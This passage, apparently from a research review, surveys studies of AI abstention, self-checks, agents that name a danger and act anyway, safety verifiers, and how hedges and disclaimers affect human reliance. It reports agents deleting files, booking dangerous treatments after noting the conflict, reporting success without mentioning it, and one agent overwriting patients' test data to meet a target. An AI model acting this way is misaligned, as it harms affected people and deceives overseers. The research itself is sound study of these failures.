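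The prompts did little to improve the models' knowledge. When Zong and colleagues counted the models' best guesses along with their answers, the overall error rate changed only modestly. Most of the benefit came from choosing which answers to show, and an outside system could sometimes choose just as well. With the full prompt, 36% of the answers GPT-5 mini showed were wrong. When the researchers instead kept the same number of its highest-rated answers, 32% were wrong. For Llama, the full prompt did better.

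Instructions to abstain work best when the reason for abstaining is visible in the prompt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which models were told to abstain if evidence was missing. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 questions that came without supporting text, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62. In a separate 50-question test, the two newer models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A model can see that a passage is missing without assessing its own knowledge, but the question about Kalai's birthday required that assessment.

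### Reviewing an answer without new information

A model can review its answer instead of declining to give one, but the review may make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If the review corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong, the model gains 6 right answers and loses 7. A model that starts out more accurate has to be more selective in its changes to avoid a net loss.

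In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) examined how well a system could tell good revisions from bad ones. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary reporting that other models disagreed, without evidence or arguments, and answered again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly explained that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the reverse after three other models chose it.

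A revision is harmful if the first answer was right. Blocking only the harmful revisions therefore requires determining whether the first answer was right, which is the same problem as before the review. The best signals Hu could extract identified right answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89 across six families of open models. The reasons a model wrote for its revision were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46.

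Hu also steered the models along an internal direction associated with correctness. This changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. In the experiments, the pressure came from other models, but the argument applies equally to a user who asks "Are you sure?" without adding information.

Disagreement between two independent answers suggests that at least one is wrong. Kalai and colleagues used this to build a simple self-check. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system showed the first answer; otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The approximate percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

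| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5 by withholding doubtful answers, some of which were right. When the rules required an answer to every question, the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two attempts, and accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 points. The models were much better at detecting doubtful answers than at finding better ones.

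A consistency check also misses any mistake the model makes both times. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether ten leading models applied concepts the same way when writing an answer and when later evaluating it. In a clinical test of physician-confirmed mistakes, the more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to those mistakes. The comparison covers only ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as confirmation that its answer is correct.

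Consulting other models helps only if their errors differ. In Hu's simulations, groups that began mostly wrong tended to settle on a shared wrong answer, and increasing the group size from 6 to 24 did not help. A unanimous wrong panel also led to about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Hu recommends adding retrieved evidence or an outside check before the model revises, so that it does not rely only on its own doubt.

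## When a model names a danger and goes ahead

Models often answer even when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty, and they overestimate their success on long programming tasks. When they work as agents, they may also take steps they recognise as dangerous.

### Knowing, noticing and acting

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model invents the output of each tool, so no real file or account is at risk. From 934 runs they selected 328 in which an agent had taken a risky step, and they posed each case in three ways:

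- In the knowledge test, the model reads a short summary and says whether the action was risky. One summary describes a user who needs disk space and an agent that deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the full record of the run, including every tool call and its result.
- In the execution test, the model receives the record up to the point just before the risky step and continues the task. Another language model scores the safety of its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

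| Model | Called the summary risky | Called the full record risky | Acted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The tests measure different abilities. The disk summary already includes the missing check, so the model only has to know that deleting files unchecked is risky. In a full record, the model has to find the important detail among the tool outputs. In one record, an agent switched a pedestrian crossing to "walk" after a tool had reported a green light for the traffic that drives across it, and GPT-4o mini judged that run not risky.

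In the live task, nobody asks about risk, so the model has to raise the question itself while working on something else, and then change its next step based on the answer. For example, when a user wanted Claude 3 Opus to delete every to-do item with "Test" in the title, it deleted two unfinished items, about an exam and a presentation, without checking first.

Every case contained a risk, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. *ManagerBench* (2025) avoids this problem by asking which of two options is more harmful. The models rated harm similarly to people, but many of them still chose harmful options to reach their goals.

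Tang and colleagues also chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13.3% average doesn't show how often agents act safely in ordinary use. Their standard for safety was strict. The user had asked for the to-do items to be deleted, and some people would not call deleting them unsafe.

More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution. Across the nine models, the correlation between this gap and their scores on a public chat ranking was −0.06. The execution test scored only what the models did, so it can't explain the gap. A model that deletes an important file may have overlooked the danger, or noticed it and deleted the file anyway.

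### Labelling recognition and action separately

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) examined both what a model wrote and what it did. It started with 157 recorded agent runs in which the risk was accidental, without an attacker. It cut each run off at a decision and varied the circumstances, for example by increasing the number of people affected, to produce 1,249 items.

Each of 20 models wrote a thought and then its next action. Three other language models voted on whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe. A thought counted as recognising the risk only if it treated the risk as a reason for concern, not merely as a fact.

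Half of the items had a safe way to do what the user asked. In one scenario, the user wants the computer to shut down at midnight. If a video editor is open and the system warns of data loss, a safe agent has to wait or ask first. If all work is saved, the agent can shut the computer down, and refusing would be overcautious.

The five frontier models acted unsafely on 5.4% to 7.4% of items with a safe way to comply, and on 26.8% to 40.0% of items without one. The open-weight models, which were mostly smaller and older, did so on 12.0% to 21.5% and 57.9% to 82.6%, respectively. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when safety required them to interrupt the task.

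The next table covers the items with no safe way to comply. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Recognised the risk | Unsafe after recognising it | Unsafe without recognising it | Share of unsafe actions that followed recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% | 79% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 66% | 52% |
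| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 17% | 80% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 15% | 78% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 17% | 78% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 56% | 88% | 41% |

Models acted much more safely when they recognised a risk, especially the frontier models. Recognition may not have caused the difference, since an obvious danger may be easier both to notice and to avoid. Llama 3.3 70B still acted unsafely more than half the time after recognising a risk.

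A model that notices most risks has fewer failures caused by missing one. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely after only 22% of the risks it recognised, but these failures made up about half of its unsafe actions.

Shang and colleagues also analysed 447 unsafe actions from two kinds of variation. In one, the action affected more people or things. In the other, nobody could review the action before it took effect. In 77% of these cases, the model did not explicitly recognise the risk in its thought. In 22%, it named the risk and then took the unsafe action. The other four cases had no label for whether the model recognised the risk.

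In one scenario, a user wanted to share a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers with an outside marketing agency. Most of the nine models shown held back. In a revised version of the request, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was unavailable for questions, and all nine models shared the file. Eight now treated it as ordinary contact data, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns about privacy law but shared it anyway.

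The split between missed and recognised risks is less certain than the rates of unsafe action. When people labelled a sample, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for whether an action was safe but only 0.51 for whether a risk was recognised. The recognition labels depend on a fine distinction between mentioning a risk and being concerned about it, so the 77% and 22% are rough estimates.

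### Missed risks and ignored warnings

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 15 combinations of model and agent software on 263 risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent. Depending on the system, agents took an unsafe action without recognising the risk in 13% to 49% of runs. In another 2% to 8%, they reported the risk but still went ahead, or warned the user only after the unsafe step. These ignored or late warnings accounted for 7% to 30% of each system's unsafe runs.

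Results from November 2026 are less consistent with this pattern. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built office tasks in which no single screen reveals the danger. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, while another page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. A server log records whether the agent confirms the booking.

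Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed the harmful step in 78.0% of runs, and in 98.8% of those it never mentioned the relevant fact about the person. With reasoning, the harmful rate fell to 51.9%. But in at least 63% of those harmful runs, or about a third of all runs with reasoning, the model had written down the conflict before confirming the step.

A later build of the same model did much better, completing the harmful step in 15.2% of runs with reasoning. In more than 80% of the runs where it completed the step, it had stated the conflict. In one run, an agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this "a potential safety issue" and confirmed the scan. The agents usually reported success to the user without mentioning the conflict.

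Claude and GPT models had harm rates of at most 3.6% on this test, although some also left many harmless tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed no harmful bookings and completed 78% of the harmless versions.

Most failures in these tests come from missed risks, though a real minority come from ignored warnings. SEAM is the main exception, because reasoning helped its open models notice more dangers but did not always stop the models from going ahead. The same thing can happen without tools. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found chat responses that included safety considerations but still gave harmful instructions.

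### Why recognising a risk may not stop the action

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term judgment-action gap for the difference between what a model judges right as an observer and what it does as the agent. The information behind the judgment might fade before the model chooses an action, or it might remain but have little influence on the choice.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in open versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The models faced the same scenarios in two forms. In one, they had to allow or block a tool call that broke a stated policy, and in the other they had to choose their next tool call.

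The researchers trained a probe on the models' activations during the allow-or-block question, then applied it unchanged to activations from the choice of action. At the best layers, it still distinguished safe calls from unsafe ones, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. Information about whether a call was safe was therefore still present when the model chose.

Steering showed that this information had little effect on the choice. The researchers found one direction in the activations that pushed the model's verdict towards "block" and another that pushed its choice away from the unsafe call. At the same strength, the verdict direction had at most 4% of the other direction's effect on the choice. A model's verdict and its action therefore seem to depend on partly separate computations.

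The result also held when the model gave a "block" verdict and then chose an action in the same text. Strengthening the internal state behind the verdict did not reliably change the later choice, as long as the written verdict stayed the same. In Mistral, however, changing the written verdict shifted the choice strongly. These experiments measured the models' preferences among listed tool calls, so the effects may differ in longer tasks.

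Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found in *Just Do It!?* that agents sometimes justified an undesirable action in their written reasoning simply on the grounds that the user had requested it, a pattern the researchers call request-primacy. This would help explain why the models shared the customer file when the user had approved this in advance.

Performance targets can have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but found only 30. Without evidence, it decided that the test results of 25 other patients were probably data entry errors and overwrote them.

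Across 12 models, the rate of such violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Models often judged their conduct unethical when they reviewed it later. Reviewing a finished record is closer to Tang and colleagues' identification test than to carrying out a task, so these later judgements don't show that the models recognised the problem at the time.

### Safety prompts and separate verifiers

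If a model can spot a risk when asked, a developer can have it check each action before the action takes effect. Tang and colleagues compared this approach with a prompt containing detailed safety guidelines. The prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safe rate from 18.3% to 55.2%, and adding a separate verifier raised it to 79.6%.

The verifier is the same model in a separate role. It reads the record and the proposed action, and if it finds a risk, it sends back a criticism so that the agent can propose something else. Before this check, another call to the model summarizes the record, which makes the verifier's task more like the knowledge test, where the models did best.

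In one case, a user wanted to email a trading history to an accountant, but the contact file listed three addresses. When GPT-4o mini had only the verifier, it received criticism about the date range and the sensitivity of the data. It corrected the dates and sent the file to one of the addresses. When it also had the summary, the criticism focused on the lack of consent, and it asked the user to confirm the address.

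| Model | No safety prompt | Safety prompt | Verifier with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Average of eight models | 14% | 45% | 69% |

These gains came without changing the underlying model, so many of the original failures were not due to a lack of knowledge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helpfulness averaged 1.45 out of 3 with the verifier, only slightly below the 1.52 with the safety prompt. But every case was risky, so the experiment didn't measure how often a verifier would interfere with a harmless action.

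OpenSkillRisk tested a set of safety instructions written as an additional skill. Loading them in advance cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe runs from 20.5% to 7.2%. In a separate test with 40 harmless skills, however, the agents were overcautious 22.5% of the time on average. When Haiku could decide for itself whether to load the instructions, its unsafe rate fell only to 16.4%, perhaps because an agent that has not noticed a risk has little reason to look for safety advice.

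Prompts also only partly help newer models. When Zhou and colleagues added one sentence telling DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, its harmful rate with reasoning on fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The rate was only 2.1% when the user's instruction stated the specific danger.

The researchers also paused the model just before the final click and asked whether it should carry out the action. With reasoning on, this check reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points. The model answered no in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the site it was using, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact was in an email it had read earlier. When the researchers showed models all the relevant pages together, those using reasoning answered no in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. A final check is therefore much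 more likely to work if it includes the earlier evidence and can block the action.

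## Whether hedges and disclaimers raise or lower trust

When neither the model nor a separate check stops an error, only the reader can catch it. Hedges and disclaimers are meant to make readers suspicious enough to check. But people can trust an answer less and still use it, so experiments need to measure trust, checking and reliance separately.

Blanchard and colleagues review two studies in which suspicion did not lead to better decisions. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source in advance. This lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of AI-generated misinformation on them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible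 falsehoods into a model's responses while 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip. One habit among those who relied too heavily on the model was hesitating over a falsehood and then accepting it.

Most experiments focus on the final decision. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. When a hedge makes people use an answer less, it is often unclear whether they checked it or avoided it. Checking can let people keep the right answers, which they would lose along with the wrong ones if they avoided the system.

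### Hedges on individual answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers, with links to web pages, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

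One group saw these answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a personal hedge ("I'm not sure, but…") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers, "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
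| AI answers, "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The personal hedge lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that the personal wording is better at preventing errors. The groups did differ in willingness to use the system, which only the personal hedge reduced.

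The hedges barely changed how trustworthy people thought the system was. Average trustworthiness ratings, which covered qualities such as ability and integrity, were 3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with the personal hedge. However, people became less inclined to use the system.

Many participants still accepted wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but…". On the four questions that the system got wrong, participants who saw this hedge were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who saw answers without hedges and 64.7% for those without AI.

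Hedges had some effect on checking. In the group with the personal hedge, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of questions with a hedged answer and 23.0% of those with an unhedged one. These self-reports may be an imprecise measure of checking, though. Across the three groups with AI answers, people said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said a link's title was enough if it matched the answer.

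### Why a random hedge could help

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether a particular answer was wrong. People who saw the personal hedges nevertheless gave more correct answers. Within that group, accuracy was similar whether the system's answer had a hedge (75.7%) or not (73.6%), and well above the 63.9% in the group without hedges. These percentages come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from people being more cautious about the whole system.

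General caution is useful when half of a system's answers are wrong, but it can be harmful when most are right. In an exploratory analysis, the personal hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%). If these effects stayed the same for a better system, the overall effect of adding a hedge to every answer would be:

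change in accuracy = 8.4 × share of answers wrong − 3.0 × share of answers right

This gives a gain of 2.7 points at 50% accuracy and a loss of about 1.9 points at 90%. The two effects cancel out at about 74% accuracy. The impersonal hedge had larger effects in both directions, and they cancel out at about 57%.

A hedge is more useful if it appears more often on wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues found that unprompted hedges were more than twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. At the rates they found, the break-even point for the personal hedge would rise from 74% to about 86%. This calculation is only an illustration, because people may respond more strongly once they learn that a hedge is informative.

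Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated its accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy narrowed. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This matters more for catching errors than the narrower gap does.

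### The standard ChatGPT warning

A standing disclaimer can work only by making readers more careful in general. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT supporting the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could then change their answer. In one of the two conditions, the feedback came with a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

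Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio for a change was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means no difference. If 15.3% of diagnoses change without a warning, that interval corresponds to roughly 8% to 32% with one. The trial therefore found no effect, but its results are also compatible with the warning halving or doubling how often students take the advice.

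The students also relied little on ChatGPT's advice, which left little reliance for the warning to reduce. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they scored 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that another warning could hardly lower it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it, but this difference could be due to chance.

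The researchers had made every case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial measured whether students took advice, not whether they could accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### A disclaimer compared with other interventions

Bo, Wan and Anderson examined that second question with 400 online participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Each person answered four questions alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Two of the questions were logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The researchers supplied both good and bad advice, regardless of how well GPT-4o would normally do.

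Participants saw one of four versions of the advice:

- **Plain advice:** an answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same advice, followed by a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about the user's situation.
- **Highlighting:** the same advice, with red or pink marking on words to which the model had assigned a low token probability.
- **Implicit answer:** an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so that participants had to work it out.

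The analysis covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise there was no choice between them. It compares how often people followed good and bad advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people followed bad advice as readily as good advice. The table gives the results for the LSAT problems.

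| Version | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced reliance on bad advice. People shown either one also followed good advice less often, although this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and people who saw it followed slightly more of the good advice.

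The estimation task did not confirm this result. Here people could move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues measured its weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 300 to 400 after seeing advice of 500 has a weight of 0.5. The researchers calculated the ratio with three cutoffs, counting an answer as reliance if its weight exceeded 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99. The ratio was higher with the disclaimer than with plain advice at every cutoff, but the difference was never significant.

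Of the twelve comparisons of the ratio with plain advice across both tasks, only the one for the disclaimer on the LSAT problems had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such result in twelve could easily occur by chance. The consistent direction makes a small benefit plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that disclaimers help people distinguish good advice from bad. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

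Results for confidence were also mixed. On the LSAT problems, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because its members' confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice.

The disclaimer's reminder to verify had little chance to work as intended, because the researchers asked people not to consult outside sources. It could prompt them to reread the argument, but not to look anything up. On the other hand, everyone had to attempt each question before seeing the advice, which may have made them more critical than ordinary users, who often ask a chatbot first.

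### The claim that disclaimers backfire

A disclaimer might increase trust if readers take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) calls this a transparency paradox in *The Transparency Trap*. In an exploratory survey, Todkar asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top.

The evidence that disclaimers paradoxically raise trust comes from open-ended comments. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Such comments show that some people interpret disclaimers this way, but not that disclaimers raise trust on average. Todkar reports an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 but does not compare ratings with and without a disclaimer.

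People also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers, 3.26 for banners, 3.23 for small ones and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect. Even people who saw no disclaimer reported moderate influence, so these ratings are a poor measure of what real disclaimers did.

Todkar also suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, because banners above AI paragraphs had an influence rating of only 3.11. That is 0.01 below the rating for no disclaimer, and the difference is far too small to support the claim.

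Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, provide stronger evidence from three experiments with 1,262 people in total. Participants read an introduction to AI text generation and then an article on a scientific topic. The introduction was either basic or included additional information, such as the strengths or limitations of AI. The results differed between experiments:

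- In the first, descriptions of strengths and limitations led to similar ratings of the article's credibility.
- In the second, a description of limitations made the author seem less credible than a basic introduction did, but only when the article named AI as its sole author.
- In the third, a basic introduction made no difference compared with none, while descriptions of strengths and of limitations both raised credibility ratings.

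The third result is the best evidence here that information about a system's weaknesses can raise trust, perhaps because any substantial information about how a system works makes it seem more credible. But the second experiment found the opposite effect, and the researchers conclude that disclaimers alone do not affect how people perceive AI-generated text. All three experiments measured opinions of a text, so they don't show whether anyone would have relied on a wrong answer.

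The results also apply mainly to people who understood the introduction. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants right after they read it whether it was neutral or emphasised strengths or weaknesses. Of the 625 people who had passed the other checks, the researchers excluded 284 for answering incorrectly. Some had taken the basic version as praise for AI. Ordinary readers who skim a disclaimer may respond even less to it.

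In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, neither hedge significantly changed how trustworthy or transparent people found the system. Those ratings should have improved if the hedges had made it seem more honest. A few participants suspected that the system hedged to protect its credibility or avoid liability, while 102 of the 186 who saw hedges thought it had trouble answering the question.

None of these experiments found that a hedge or disclaimer significantly increased reliance on wrong answers, though some readers probably do find an AI more credible because it admits its limits. General disclaimers usually have little or no effect.

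### Labels that identify AI as the author

Unlike a warning about errors, a "made by AI" label identifies a text's source but not its reliability. Some readers may even take the label as a recommendation. In the first experiment by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, participants expected an AI to write more accurately, objectively and neutrally than a human journalist. In the dissertation *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, which includes the three experiments, Henestrosa (2025) concludes that readers may be largely indifferent to whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

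Lin and Zhang found in *Visible sources and invisible risks* that labelling posts as AI-generated can make it harder to tell true information from false. They showed 433 people in China eight health posts in the style of the social media platform Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four from accurate information and four from rumours. Some posts, chosen at random by the survey software, carried a red notice saying that a check had detected AI-generated content.

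The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts. True posts were more credible to begin with, so the label narrowed the gap between them. The label reduced the credibility of true posts more among people with more negative attitudes towards AI.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective and cost true explanations some of the authority of a human expert. They did not test this explanation, and they used only eight posts on two health topics. The pattern may also vary by country, since they describe Chinese audiences as more favourable towards AI than Western ones.

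Other studies have usually found that labels lower credibility or have little effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), for example, found that people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes a study in which researchers concluded that authorship labels were unlikely to substantially change how persuasive policy messages were.

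The distinction between labels and warnings matters for regulation. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to inform users about AI and make AI-generated content identifiable. This can tell readers where a text came from without helping them find its errors. Lin and Zhang propose adding a second notice when nobody has independently verified the information, but they have not tested this.

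### When a warning is most likely to help

Warnings seem to work better when they name a particular weakness. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three domains. For instance, a notice that a chatbot often confuses drugs with similar names would give a pharmacist something specific to check, unlike a notice that it can make mistakes.

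Developers can only warn about weaknesses they know of, and the evidence on specific warnings is still limited. None of the studies in the review compared high-risk and low-risk topics within the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people naturally check medical answers more carefully than film recommendations.

Repetition probably weakens warnings, but the experiments were too short to show by how much. The medical students saw three cases, Bo and colleagues' participants saw four pieces of advice, and Kim and colleagues' participants saw at most eight answers. A regular chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times. Bo and colleagues raise the possibility of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. They suggest varying the wording or showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely.

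A notice on every answer becomes a false alarm more often as models improve. If 5% of answers are wrong, it is a false alarm 19 times out of 20. Selective hedges would do only somewhat better. At the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, about one hedged answer in ten would be wrong, so a reader who checked one would usually find no error. Better models therefore need more selective warnings to keep readers' attention.

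Even a well-placed warning achieves little if checking takes too much effort. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people who had a plausible answer did not look for another. Those who saw AI answers without hedges searched the internet for 19.1% of the questions, compared with 92.9% for those without AI answers.

Explanations may make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations had noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues say sources help because they make answers easier to verify.

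Making the answer itself harder to use is less promising. Bo and colleagues tried this in the estimation task by leaving out the final calculation. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people spent almost twice as long on this advice as on plain advice. By the broadest measure of reliance, they followed less of the bad advice, but their use of good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

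The organisation that provides a chatbot can often check its answers better than the user can. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The ruling does not settle how much legal protection a prominent disclaimer would give, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the protection appears limited. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers who submitted AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases, treating the error as the lawyers' own failure to check.

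## Training models so that caution matches their errors

A warning helps readers most when it appears on the answers that are wrong, but ordinary training doesn't reward a model for putting it there. Some researchers have changed the training so that confidence ratings and hedges better indicate which answers are wrong. Others have trained models to decide when to answer, so that fewer wrong answers reach the reader.

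### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. To reward honest confidence too, they can use the Brier score as a penalty, subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer's true chance of being right is p, then:

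expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the (q − p)² term depends on the rating, and it is smallest when q = p. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Stating 95% gives 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625, because the exaggeration lowers the penalty a little when the answer is right and raises it much more when the answer is wrong.

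The penalty has a loophole if developers use it alone. The term p(1 − p) is also zero when an answer is certain to be wrong, so a model could give an absurd answer, rate it at 0% and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If a model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while an absurd answer with no chance of being right earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

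A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest ratings, but it lacks this property because it has no upper limit. Under it, an honestly rated answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, so the absurd answer would score better.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including sets on trivia, science and mathematics.

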